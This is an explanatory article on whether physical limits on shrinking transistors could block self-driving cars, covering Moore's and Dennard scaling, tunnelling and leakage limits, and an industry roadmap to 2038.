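# Could the Physical Limits of Transistors Block Self-Driving Cars?

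## What is transistor scaling, and why might its end stop self-driving cars?

Transistor scaling means shrinking transistors, the electronic switches inside a computer chip, so that more of them fit in a given area. For roughly half a century it was the main reason computers kept getting faster and cheaper. Scaling is now slow and is approaching limits set by the size of atoms and the behaviour of electrons.

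Self-driving cars are a good test of whether this matters for AI. The software has to process the data from the car's sensors many times a second, on a computer that the car carries and powers, so engineers can't just add more machines the way they can in a data centre. If better chips stopped coming, a technology like that looks like an early casualty. (Robotaxis already carry passengers in several cities, so for cars the question is partly about the past: could a hardware limit have stopped them, and could one still stop the versions that don't exist yet?)

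### Switches and chips

The transistor in a modern chip has three terminals that matter here: the source, the drain and the gate. A small voltage on the gate turns the current from source to drain on or off. The output of one transistor can drive the gate of the next, and a few transistors wired together form a logic gate (a different sense of "gate"), which does a very simple computation. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, while a NOT gate outputs the opposite of its input. Adders, multipliers and whole processors consist of large numbers of logic gates. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon on which the manufacturer forms all these transistors and their wiring together, instead of assembling them from separate parts.

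Since the mid-1980s, most processors have used CMOS, a way of building logic gates from complementary pairs of transistors. Its great advantage is that it uses less power. Older circuits drew power even while a gate was holding its last value, whereas a CMOS gate draws almost all of its power while its output is changing, which happens about 1% of the time even in a busy machine. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) puts the saving per computation at a factor of more than 30. Lower power matters because all the electricity a chip consumes turns into heat, which has to leave the chip.

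### Moore's law

Moore's law began as an argument about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, pointed out that each component gets cheaper as a manufacturer puts more of them on a chip, because the same silicon and packaging serve more components. Past a certain point, though, too many chips come out defective and the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at around 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling every year, and Moore saw no reason for the doubling to stop within ten years, so he projected 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

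Ten years later, at Intel, Moore broke down the sources of this growth in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). The yearly doubling implied growth of about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant wasting less of the surface on isolation and wiring. In the early years, then, shrinking itself contributed less than better packing. Moore thought the cleverness was nearly used up, with perhaps another factor of four to come, so he expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. People now call this slower rate Moore's law.

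Moore's law describes an industry's behaviour and is not a law of physics. The Computer History Museum's *1965* calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy, because engineers treated the next doubling as a target they had to hit. Intel's *Press Kit* includes cost in its definition, which is a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". *Moore's Law* (Holt, 2016) explains that the cost of a transistor is the cost of a unit of chip area multiplied by the area the transistor takes up, and that the cost per unit of area has risen with successive generations. Transistors therefore get cheaper only if their area shrinks fast enough to outweigh that rise.

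For a long time, chips became faster, more energy-efficient and cheaper per transistor as transistors shrank. Holt, who ran manufacturing at Intel, compared a Core i5 processor of the mid-2010s with the 4004, the first commercial microprocessor. The Core i5 had 3,500 times the performance and 90,000 times the energy efficiency, and its price per transistor was 60,000 times lower.

### Dennard scaling

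Moore's law covers how many transistors fit on a chip, but it doesn't explain why a chip with twice as many wouldn't need twice the power. The explanation came from IBM, where Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink transistors. Their method divides the voltages and every dimension of the transistor, including the thickness of its insulating layers, by the same factor κ. It also multiplies the concentration of the impurities that give the silicon its electrical properties by κ. The electric field inside the device then stays the same, and the small transistor works like a scale model of the large one. They checked this by building devices with κ = 5, and the measured curves of the two sizes looked very similar once they had rescaled the axes.

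Suppose a manufacturer halves everything, so that κ = 2:

| Quantity | After halving dimensions and voltages |
| --- | --- |
| Area of a transistor | one quarter |
| Transistors on the same area | 4 times as many |
| Voltage and current | one half |
| Time to switch | one half |
| Power per transistor | one quarter |
| Energy per switching event | one eighth |
| Power per unit of area | unchanged |

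The last row is Dennard scaling. The chip has four times as many transistors, each can switch twice as often, and each switch uses an eighth of the energy, so total power stays the same (4 × 2 × 1/8 = 1). A chip of the same size therefore does eight times as much switching per second and gets no hotter. Actual generations took smaller steps. The National Research Council gives a typical κ of 1.4, which halves the area of a transistor and so doubles the number on a chip, which is one step of Moore's law. While both rules held, each new generation was faster and more efficient at about the same price, and software companies could plan on that.

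### What ended in the mid-2000s

Dennard and colleagues had already noticed a problem with lowering the voltage at which a transistor turns on. Scaling requires this voltage to fall along with everything else, but if it falls too far, the transistor leaks current when it should be off, and shrinking the transistor doesn't fix this. As a result, supply voltages were falling "slowly, if at all" from the 130-nanometre generation onward, as Horowitz, Alon and colleagues reported in 2005 in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*.

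If the voltage stays fixed in the halving example, the chip produces more heat per unit of area. The energy of each switch depends on the square of the voltage and on the capacitance, which is roughly the amount of charge the circuit has to move for each volt. Halving the dimensions still halves the capacitance, so the energy per switch falls to a half, instead of the eighth that Dennard's recipe would give. Four times as many transistors, switching twice as fast at half the energy each, produce four times the heat on the same area. Even if the designer leaves the clock (the rate at which the chip steps through its work) unchanged, the heat per unit of area doubles.

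Horowitz and colleagues found that power density had risen about thirtyfold since the mid-1980s, largely because designers had pushed clock speeds up faster than the transistors themselves were speeding up. By the early 2000s the fastest processors were near the limit for air cooling, which the National Research Council puts at about 130 watts. In 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to the Pentium 4, and brought forward chips with two processors. According to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*, the apparent reason was trouble with power consumption and with making high-frequency chips.

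The break shows up clearly in the long-run figures. Before 2004 the speed of a single processor, with clock rate as the measure, grew about a hundredfold per decade. For the period after 2004 the National Research Council reported and forecast growth of only about a factor of two per decade. The number of transistors per chip meanwhile kept climbing on its old curve. So what ended was Dennard scaling, and Moore's law outlived it by years. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put more processors side by side, which speeds up only the kind of work that programmers can split into parts. (The arithmetic in neural networks, the models behind most current AI, splits up very well.)

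### Cars, from 1965 to 2016

The link between transistors and cars is as old as Moore's law. In the second paragraph of his 1965 article, Moore listed some wonders that integrated circuits would bring: home computers, "automatic controls for automobiles" and personal portable communications equipment. Imec's *Moore's law*, an explainer from the Belgian chip research institute, changes the second item to "self-driving cars". That is a stronger claim than Moore's, since his phrase could also describe cruise control or electronic fuel injection. Still, he expected cheap components to put automatic control into cars, and the idea that a lack of them could keep it out reverses his reasoning.

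Half a century later, in MIT Technology Review's *Moore's Law Is Dead. Now What?* (2016), Thomas Wenisch, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, asked whether the end of Moore's law would be a problem for mobile devices, data centres and self-driving cars. "I think yes, but on different timescales," he answered. Intel had just delayed its next generation of transistors from 2016 to late 2017, and the industry was scrapping its shared technology roadmap. Wenisch guessed that phones had "a generation or two more runway", since their chips were a little behind the leading edge and didn't yet use every design trick from larger processors. He said data centres would be affected sooner, because their owners bought each new generation as soon as it appeared, but he gave no date for cars.

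In the same article, Neil Thompson of MIT considered what might replace shrinking. Companies could design chips better or specialise them for particular algorithms. Thompson granted that these things matter but asked, "are they of the same scale?" He also thought the industry would lose the predictability of Moore's law, which had let a software company count on a known amount of computing two years ahead and let Intel count on there being software that needed it. But Holt argued the same year that there was "no reason to predict an early end" to shrinking, and earlier predictions of one had failed.

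### Counting computation

A car's computing power can be measured in operations per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. Makers of car computers usually quote TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, and these operations are usually on small whole numbers.

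Either figure is hard to interpret without knowing the precision, which is the number of bits used to represent each number. A 32-bit number can take about 4.3 billion values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. Low-precision arithmetic needs fewer transistors and less energy per operation, and neural networks often work well with it, so the same chip can have several ratings that differ by large factors. In labels such as FP32, FP16 and FP4, FP stands for floating point, the standard format for fractional numbers, and the digits give the number of bits.

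Energy efficiency, the number of operations a chip performs per joule, is a more informative measure for a car. A computer that delivers 100 TOPS while drawing 50 watts performs 2 trillion operations per joule. (A watt is one joule per second, so operations per joule equal operations per second per watt.) Price-performance is the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys.

AI systems use computing for training and inference. Training fits a model to data by adjusting the model's internal numbers over a great many examples until its outputs are good. Inference runs the finished model on new input. Training takes far more computing than a single run of the finished model, as MIT Technology Review noted in 2017, when renting 800 graphics processors from Amazon for a week cost about $120,000. Developers train a driving model in a data centre, where the work can take weeks and fill a building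 with computers. Inference happens inside the car, within a fraction of a second, on whatever power the car can spare. Data-centre chips might therefore be too weak or too expensive to train a good enough driving model, or the chip in the car might be too weak, too hot or too expensive to run one.

### The argument for a block

The worry is easier to examine as an argument with four premises:

1. Transistors stop shrinking.
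2. Once they stop, computing per watt and per dollar stops improving.
3. The technology needs more computing than is available at that point, within the power and price that it can bear.
4. Nothing else makes up the gap.

Together, these claims imply that self-driving cars will never arrive, but the argument fails if any one of them is false. Manufacturers might keep finding ways to shrink transistors. Shrinking might stop while designers keep getting more operations per joule and per dollar. The chips on sale when progress stops might already be good enough for self-driving cars. Or better algorithms might reduce the computing that driving requires until it fits on existing hardware.

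The end of shrinking and the end of improvement are separate claims. Transistors shrank and computing improved together for decades, but in the mid-2000s the speed of a single processor nearly stopped rising while transistors kept shrinking. Whether the reverse can happen, with computing still getting cheaper after transistors stop shrinking, is an engineering question that the physics of small transistors doesn't settle. A proof that no transistor can be smaller than a certain size would therefore establish that shrinking stops, but nothing about cars. The argument also needs all four of its premises to be true. Someone who gave each a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it, would put the chance that transistor limits block self-driving cars at about 24%.

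The conclusion that transistor limits would delay self-driving cars or raise their price requires much weaker assumptions than the conclusion that they would block them. Suppose a driving system needs ten times as much computing per watt as current chips offer. The gap closes in a little under seven years if efficiency doubles every two years, but takes about twenty if it doubles every six. The longer delay could ruin a company, but it wouldn't prevent self-driving cars. A manufacturer that didn't want to wait could install ten chips, which would make the car more expensive and require more electricity and cooling. The expense might be justified for a robotaxi that earns fares all day but not for a family car. Transistor limits would block self-driving cars only if the gap stayed open permanently at any price buyers would pay. Wenisch's "yes" in 2016 didn't go that far, because he was answering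 whether the end of Moore's law would be a problem, and a long delay or an expensive car would be one.

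## What physically stops a transistor from getting smaller?

The argument's first premise, that transistors stop shrinking, depends on several physical effects, most of which involve electrons getting past an energy barrier. In a typical transistor, the source and the drain hold many mobile electrons, and the silicon between them, called the channel, acts as the barrier. The gate sits next to the channel behind a thin insulator, and its voltage raises or lowers the barrier. Lowering the barrier lets current flow. Raising it should stop almost all of the current, but some electrons still have enough energy to get over the barrier, and others tunnel through it.

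### Over the barrier

At any temperature above absolute zero, electrons have a spread of energies, and a few always have enough to clear the barrier. The share that can clear a height E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At best, a voltage V on the gate lowers the barrier by qV, where q is the charge of an electron, so it multiplies the current by e^(qV/kT). For a tenfold change in current, qV/kT has to equal ln(10), which gives

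V = ln(10) · kT/q

At 300 kelvin (27 °C), kT/q is about 25.9 millivolts and ln(10) is about 2.30, so an ideal transistor needs roughly 60 millivolts for each tenfold change in current. Engineers call this voltage the subthreshold swing. The formula contains no length, so making the transistor smaller doesn't help. Real transistors need somewhat more, because part of the gate voltage drops across the insulator. *CMOS design near the limit of scaling* (Taur, 2002) gives about 80 millivolts for a reasonable design.

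This is why the supply voltage stopped falling. Taur considered a chip with 100 million transistors at 100 °C and allowed each one that is off to leak a few hundred-millionths of an ampere, or a few amperes in total. To stay within that limit, the threshold voltage, at which a transistor turns on, has to be at least about 0.2 volts. Lowering it by another 0.1 volts would multiply the leakage by about ten. The supply voltage has to be several times the threshold for fast switching, so Taur expected it to level off at around 1 volt. The supply voltage fell from 5 volts in the early 1990s to 1.2 volts around 2005, according to *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*, an essay that began as a paper for a 2024 electronics conference.

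The derivation assumes that electrons have to climb over the barrier. In a tunnel transistor they pass through it, and the gate controls how easily, so the 60-millivolt limit doesn't apply. According to the essay, tunnel transistors had always delivered too little current. In August 2026, a team at Hong Kong Polytechnic University announced one with a high current and a swing well below 60 millivolts at room temperature (LiveNews.co.nz, *PolyU develops quantum-tunnelling field-effect transistor*, 2026). It needed a gate-voltage range of 160 millivolts instead of the usual 800. This could matter a great deal if anyone can build chips from such devices, because *Minimum Energy Digital Computing With Steep Subthreshold Swing Tunnel FETs* shows that the best supply voltage and the minimum energy are both proportional to the swing in circuits that run below threshold.

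### How low the voltage could go

Below some supply voltage, the two outputs of a logic gate blur together. For a NOT gate, the minimum is

V_min = 2(kT/q) · ln(1 + S / (ln(10) · kT/q))

where S is the swing. With the ideal swing of 60 millivolts, the fraction equals 1 and the minimum is 2 × 25.9 × ln(2), or about 36 millivolts. Zhai, Blaauw and colleagues (2004), in *Theoretical and Practical Limits of Dynamic Voltage Scaling*, calculated 48 millivolts for a more typical swing of 90. Working silicon has come close to this. Hwang (2011), in *Supply-Voltage Scaling Close to the Fundamental Limit Under Process Variations*, describes two chains of 1,000 NOT gates that ran at 50 and 60 millivolts.

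Useful circuits need far higher voltages, because electrical noise and small differences between transistors can easily corrupt signals of 30 or 40 millivolts. Very low voltages also waste energy. Zhai and colleagues simulated a chain of 50 NOT gates and lowered the voltage step by step. The switching energy fell with the square of the voltage. But below the threshold voltage, current falls exponentially, so each computation takes exponentially longer and every transistor leaks current for longer. Leakage energy overtook switching energy at 180 millivolts. The total energy per computation was lowest at about 200 millivolts and rose below that. A circuit whose transistors are mostly idle uses the least energy at an even higher voltage, because more transistors leak for each one that switches.

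### Through the barrier

In quantum mechanics, an electron has some chance of crossing a barrier even when it lacks the energy to climb it. This is called tunnelling. For a barrier of width a, the probability is roughly

P ≈ exp(−2a√(2mE) / ħ)

where E is the height of the barrier above the electron's energy, m is the electron's effective mass in that material, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The width is in the exponent, so tunnelling is negligible in a thick barrier and grows very quickly over the last few nanometres.

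The problem appeared first in the gate insulator, which for decades was silicon dioxide. Taur calculated that the oxide's thickness has to be 1/20 to 1/25 of the channel's length. By 2002, that meant about 3 nanometres, or a few layers of atoms. He estimated that the thinnest tolerable oxide was 1.0 to 1.5 nanometres, and that lowering the voltage would help little. Intel avoided this limit in 2007 by switching to a "high-k" insulator, which gives the gate the same control over the channel with a thicker layer. The limit was specific to silicon dioxide, and transistors continued to shrink after the industry replaced it.

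Tunnelling from source to drain is harder to avoid, because the barrier is the channel itself. A simple estimate gives a minimum silicon channel of about 1.2 nanometres, but Strikha, Kurchak and Morozovska (2020), in *Fundamental constraints for the length of the MOSFET conduction channel*, argue that this is much too low because it treats the barrier as a rectangle. In a working transistor, the voltage on the drain tilts the barrier, so electrons tunnel through a region much shorter than the channel. Correcting for this roughly triples the estimate. They also cite simulations of silicon nanowires in which almost all of the leakage goes over the barrier at a gate length of 12 nanometres. A few electrons tunnel through it at 10 nanometres, and a significant share do at 7. At 5 nanometres, the gate can no longer control the current by changing the height of the barrier.

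Engineers can partly limit tunnelling, because electrons with a higher effective mass tunnel less. Mehrotra, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Engineering Nanowire n-MOSFETs at Lg < 8 nm*, simulated five kinds of nanowire and found that squeezing silicon in the right direction raises this mass. Even with a 3-nanometre channel, the squeezed wire carried over 10,000 times as much current when on as when off. But heavier electrons also move more slowly, and tunnelling still pushes the swing above 60 millivolts, however good the gate is.

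The exact length at which electrons stop leaking also depends on the metal contacts. *Ab Initio Transfer Length Method Simulations of Tunneling Limits in 2D Semiconductors* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) computes this length atom by atom for molybdenum disulfide, a semiconductor that forms sheets three atoms thick. It fell below 4 nanometres in some of the simulated structures, according to *新方法预测晶体管缩小的物理极限值* (Zhang, 2026).

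### Losing control of the channel

In a short channel, the drain's electric field reaches far enough to lower the barrier near the source, so the transistor leaks even when the gate should be holding it off. Hoeneisen and Mead (1972) described the extreme case, called punch-through. The source and drain are each surrounded by a zone without mobile charge, and when the two zones meet, current can flow between the source and drain.

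In Taur's analysis, the drain's influence falls off with channel length L as e^(−πL/2λ), where λ is a length that depends on the thickness of the insulator and on how deep the gate's field reaches into the silicon. The shortest useful channel is about 1.5 to 2 times λ, so a shorter channel needs a thinner insulator, a thinner active silicon layer, or both. Taur expected conventional flat transistors to reach a channel length of about 20 nanometres at room temperature.

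The industry then changed the shape of the transistor. In a FinFET, which Intel put into production in 2011, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides. In the newer gate-all-around design, the gate surrounds a flat sheet of silicon. Both designs give the gate more control over the channel, but they still need thin silicon. In silicon thinner than about 3 to 5 nanometres, electrons scatter off the surfaces much more often and lose mobility, as *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* (2025) explains. Narrow sheets have a similar problem, and *Breaking the width-scaling limit in high-performance atomically thin 2D nanoribbon transistors* (2026) reports that channel widths have stopped shrinking at about 40 to 50 nanometres.

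These limits apply to silicon. A sheet of molybdenum disulfide is naturally thin and has no broken bonds at its surface, so its electrons scatter less. Silicon may not need replacing soon, though. *Scaling Nanoribbon Transistors with Monolayer Transition Metal Dichalcogenides* (2025) predicts that gate-all-around silicon will keep scaling for at least another decade, but doubts that silicon sheets thinner than 3 nanometres will work.

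### Counting atoms and photons

Manufacturers traditionally set a transistor's threshold voltage by adding dopants, which are atoms of other elements, to the channel. The dopants land at random, so their number varies from one transistor to the next. A channel region 25 nanometres long, 25 wide and 10 deep, with 5 × 10¹⁸ dopants per cubic centimetre, contains about 31 of them on average. The typical variation is about the square root of that, between 5 and 6 atoms, or 18%. With 10,000 dopants it would be 1%. Two neighbouring transistors of the same design can therefore turn on at noticeably different voltages, and a chip with billions of transistors will contain some extreme cases. Manufacturers usually address this by leaving the channel undoped, which they began doing at gate lengths below 100 nanometres, according to *A Compact Model of Silicon-Based Nanowire Field Effect Transistor for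 Circuit Simulation* (2014). That removes one source of variation, but rough edges and uneven thickness remain.

Printing the pattern also introduces randomness. Lithography machines shine light through or off a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the previous kind. Each extreme ultraviolet photon carries 14 times as much energy, so the same dose contains 14 times fewer photons. At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 2,000 photons fall on a square 10 nanometres across. If the coating absorbs a fifth of them, the number absorbed varies by about 5% from one square to the next. The chemical reactions in the coating add more randomness. Across billions of features, a few holes fail to open and a few lines touch. A larger dose reduces the problem, but each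 wafer then takes longer to expose, which raises its cost.

### Wires

The wires that connect transistors don't benefit from shrinking in the same way. A wire's delay is proportional to its resistance times its capacitance. Halving all its dimensions, including its length, doubles the resistance and halves the capacitance, so the delay stays the same. Under Dennard scaling, the same shrink would have made the transistors at either end twice as fast. A wire that still has to cross the whole chip can't get shorter, so its resistance and delay both quadruple. Very thin wires have even higher resistance because electrons scatter off their rough edges.

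Markov (2014) recounts in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that until 2000, most of the delay in a chip came from its logic gates. By 2014, most of it came from wiring, and a signal could no longer cross a chip in one clock cycle. Designers had gone from four layers of wiring to as many as 16, with thick wires for long distances. In high-performance chips, 50 to 80% of the gates were repeaters, which only boost signals along the way. Making transistors smaller does not speed up a chip whose speed depends on its wiring.

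### The smallest possible switch

These obstacles all belong to particular designs and materials, and a different kind of switch might avoid them, but some limits apply more widely. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT·ln(2) of energy as heat. At 300 kelvin this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012. It applies to erasure, so a computer that never erased anything could in theory use less. In *The fundamental limit on binary switching energy for terascale integration (TSI)*, Meindl and Davis (2000) derived the same minimum for sending a bit, from both an ideal transistor and a wire treated as a noisy communication channel.

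A practical switch can't run at this energy. If the barrier is only kT·ln(2) high, an electron has a 50% chance of crossing it by accident, so the switch can't store a bit reliably. An error rate of one in 10¹⁸ requires a barrier of about 41 kT, roughly 60 times as high.

In *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003) calculated how small a switch could be under the most favourable assumptions. They modelled it as a single electron in one of two wells separated by a barrier, with the left well representing 0 and the right well 1. They gave the electron the minimum energy, kT·ln(2), and applied Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely an electron can have both a position and a momentum. The smallest size is then about 1.5 nanometres, which is ħ divided by the electron's momentum, √(2m·kT·ln(2)). The corresponding switching time is about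 0.04 picoseconds. The industry's roadmap at the time ended with a gate length of 9 nanometres, only six times the minimum size.

Heat was a much tighter limit than size. If such switches covered a chip and all ran at full speed, they would produce 5 to 10 million watts per square centimetre, compared with about 6,000 from the surface of the Sun. The best experimental liquid cooling had removed 790 watts per square centimetre from silicon, and Zhirnov and colleagues thought several hundred was a practical ceiling. Refrigerating the chip would sharpen its switching, but the refrigerator would use more energy than the chip saved. When Zhirnov and colleagues slowed their ideal switches and spread them out to match the last chips on the roadmap, the switches produced about as much heat as the roadmap's 93 watts per square centimetre. They concluded that a new device that also works by moving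 electrons over barriers might not do much better than CMOS, and that designers would have to trade density against speed.

The 1.5-nanometre limit isn't absolute. In the same model, a higher barrier allows a smaller switch but produces more heat. Some devices also work differently. In reply, *Physical limits on binary logic switch scaling* (Lent, Liu and Timler, 2004) described cells that store a bit in the arrangement of charge, including molecular versions notably smaller than 1.5 nanometres. Working prototypes of these cells needed cryogenic temperatures.

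### Why so many limits proved loose

Engineers have long predicted that transistors would stop shrinking. *Physical Limits of Silicon CMOS*, a book chapter from the French laboratory CEA-LETI, lists supposed limits at 1 micrometre, 100 nanometres and 10 nanometres, and says that all of them had proved wrong. Such predictions can fail because they assume a particular transistor design. An estimate in the National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* put the minimum channel length at about 100 nanometres, assuming uniform doping and an oxide 3 nanometres thick. The same calculation with a better doping profile gave 50 nanometres.

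Markov's review is mostly about how engineers get around apparent limits. Diffraction seems to rule out printing features smaller than the wavelength divided by 2.8, or 69 nanometres for 193-nanometre light. Manufacturers still used that light down to the 14-nanometre generation, by distorting the masks so that the blurred image came out right and by printing one layer in several passes. Other limits are too loose to have any practical effect. Calculations from basic physical constants predicted that Moore's law would last another 150 or 600 years, while the industry estimated 10 to 20. Markov recommends examining the assumptions behind a limit, since they show possible ways around it.

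But forecasters have also been too optimistic. The industry once expected processors to reach 10 gigahertz at the 45-nanometre generation, and they reached 3 or 4. Some predicted limits on size have also held up well. *Nanoscale Field-Effect Transistors*, an analysis from 1997, assumed a nearly ideal structure and concluded that silicon logic would work down to channels of about 10 nanometres. Production transistors are still larger than 10 nanometres, even in the era of "2 nm" chips, according to KAIST's *Prof. Yong-Hoon Kim's Team Develops Computational Design Tech*. Afzalian (2025), in *Ab-initio-NEGF Fundamental Roadmap for Carbon-Nanotube and Two-Dimensional-Material MOSFETs*, simulated the leading replacements for silicon and found a path to 5-nanometre gates and 0.5-volt supplies. Estimates that account for source-drain tunnelling deserve more trust than the old walls did, because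 they have mostly stayed between about 4 and 10 nanometres for almost thirty years.

### Transistors with one-nanometre gates

Laboratories have nevertheless made far smaller devices. *Two-Dimensional Na2LiAlP2 Crystal for High-Performance Field-Effect Transistors* (2025) describes a transistor with a molybdenum disulfide channel and a gate 1 nanometre long, which carries over 100,000 times as much current when on as when off. Another carries 1,000,000 times as much when on (*1,000,000 On/Off Ratio in Sub-1 nm Channel Length Carbon Nanotube/Monolayer MoS2/Carbon Nanotube*). Its current runs vertically through a single sheet of the same material between two carbon nanotubes, so the channel is only as long as the sheet is thick, 0.65 nanometres. The smallest is probably a single molecule ringed by 12 indium atoms, with a gate size of 0.167 nanometres. McKenzie (2023) described it in *Physics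 World* as "the absolute hard limit for Moore's law".

These records conflict with the tunnelling estimates less than they seem to, because a 1-nanometre gate doesn't imply a 1-nanometre barrier. The channel can extend beyond the gate on both sides, and *Quantum Transport Simulation of Sub-1-nm Gate Length Monolayer MoS2 Transistors* (2024) found that these uncovered stretches change the width of the barrier. They also take up space on the chip, as do the source, the drain and their contacts, so a much shorter gate may save little area.

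A chip needs billions of transistors that all work. If it has 10 billion and one in a million fails, 10,000 are dead. For half of the chips to be flawless, the failure rate has to be below about one in 14 billion. Spare circuits relax this requirement somewhat, especially in memory. A research group that makes one excellent transistor shows that the physics allows it, but provides little evidence about the failure rate.

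Sheet materials are also hard to work with. Jeong (2026) explains in *복잡한 물질 적층 공정 간소화→초미세·초저전력 반도체 만든다* that an insulator doesn't stick evenly to their surface, metal contacts can damage them, and stacking the sheets one at a time doesn't suit mass production. The article also reports a possible solution. Researchers at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science converted parts of one film into the insulator and the contacts by swapping its atoms. Their transistor had a swing of 61.3 millivolts, almost the ideal, and they built a working NOT gate, but they haven't yet extended the process to whole wafers. That step can take a long time. Researchers announced a silicon transistor with a 3-nanometre channel in 2003, and manufacturers still don't use one.

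### Nature, silicon and money

The obstacles differ in what it would take to get past them:

| Obstacle | Where it bites | Kind of limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat from erasing a bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K | Law of nature, for any device that erases information |
| Swing of 60 millivolts | Any size, at room temperature | Law of nature, for electrons going over a barrier |
| Source-drain tunnelling | Channels below roughly 4 to 8 nm | Law of nature, but the length depends on the material |
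| Gate-insulator tunnelling | Oxide below 1.0 to 1.5 nm | Limit of silicon dioxide, which high-k insulators overcame |
| Surface scattering | Silicon thinner than 3 to 5 nm | Limit of silicon |
| Random dopants | Channels with dozens of dopants | Limit of doped channels |
| Random exposure and defects | Worse with each smaller feature | Largely a limit of cost |

Wiring and heat limit how fast and how densely transistors can usefully work together more than how small one can be. How much leakage is tolerable depends on the product. *Device scaling limits of Si MOSFETs and their application dependencies* (2001) examined memory, portable devices and fast processors, and concluded that scaling has a separate end point for each application.

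Cost also limits how small transistors can get, but not at a fixed size in nanometres. An extreme ultraviolet machine costs over $150 million, and McKenzie reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, planned to spend $33 billion on a factory for its 2-nanometre generation, compared with $15–20 billion for a 5-nanometre plant. He expects economics to determine how far Moore's law goes. A company could stop shrinking transistors while physics still allowed smaller ones, because too few customers would pay for the next factory.

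## How close are today's chips to those limits?

Today's best chips have not yet reached those limits. Tunnelling should ruin a silicon transistor whose channel is shorter than about 4 to 8 nanometres. Manufacturers sell "2 nm" chips, but no part of these chips measures 2 nanometres. The real dimensions are much larger, so there is still room to shrink, although the industry plans to use surprisingly little of it.

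### What "2 nm" means

A node is a generation of chip manufacturing. TSMC calls its current one N2, for 2 nanometres, and its next one A14, for 14 angstroms, or 1.4 nanometres. According to IBM Research's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip*, node names used to match the width of certain metal wires on the chip but stopped doing so many generations ago. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) calls the names "industry marketing". Even the IBM article misleadingly describes the company's new "0.7 nm" chip as having parts 0.7 nanometres wide, and explains only near the end that the figure is a label.

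Three real measurements are more useful: gate pitch, metal pitch and cell height. Gate pitch is the smallest centre-to-centre distance between neighbouring transistor gates, and metal pitch is the same distance for neighbouring wires. Cell height refers to standard cells, the ready-made blocks designers build chips from, each containing a logic gate or another small circuit. Cells vary in width but share one height so that they fit together in rows. That height is the metal pitch times the number of wire positions, or tracks, across the cell. A typical N2 process has a metal pitch of 22 nanometres and 6 tracks, so its cells are 132 nanometres high. Engineers multiply gate pitch by cell height to get a basic unit of area, which they use as a rough measure of how densely a process packs logic.

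The names of chip processes don't match their physical dimensions. Intel's 18A, which competes with N2, has a gate pitch of 50 nanometres and, in its denser version, a cell height of 160 nanometres. TSMC's N3 is a generation older by name, but its gate pitch is 45 nanometres. The pitch has to leave room for the gate, the metal contacts on either side and the insulation between them, so it can't be compared directly with the tunnelling limit, which applies to the channel.

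Today's transistors are also close to the physical minimum of 60 millivolts on the gate for each tenfold change in current, so better gates can't lower that voltage much further. More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026) gives 80 to 100 millivolts for older flat transistors, 65 to 85 for FinFETs, and an expected 60 to 75 for the gate-all-around transistors now replacing FinFETs.

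### The plan up to 2038

Imec, the Belgian research institute, develops new processes with the large chipmakers and their suppliers. In May 2026 it presented a roadmap that runs to about 2041. The dates and dimensions below come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (2026), and the last column is derived from them.

| Node | Expected | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Tracks | Logic density, N2 = 1 |
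| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N2 | now | 48 | 132 | 6 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–2031 | 42 | 98 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 | 64 | 4 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3 | 3.2 |

Between N2 and A3, the unit of area falls from 48 × 132 = 6,336 square nanometres to 39 × 50 = 1,950. The same area of silicon would hold about 3.2 times as much logic after 12 years, a doubling every seven years. At Moore's pace of one doubling every two years, it would hold 64 times as much. The node names make progress look closer to Moore's pace, because shrinking a real feature from 2 nanometres to 0.3 would increase density 44-fold.

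Reducing the distance between gates, called the gate pitch, contributes only a factor of 1.23 to the gain, while reducing the cell height contributes 2.64. The gate pitch doesn't change from A10 to A5, a period of about five years. Tom's Hardware calls this "almost an admission" that classical scaling is running out. The remaining gains come mostly from rearrangement, the same kind of cleverness that Moore in 1975 thought engineers had nearly used up.

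The first step of the roadmap is fairly safe. Imec's dimensions imply that density rises by a factor of 1.22 from N2 to A14, and TSMC promises its customers a factor of 1.23 for logic. The later steps depend on transistors and machines that nobody has used in production.

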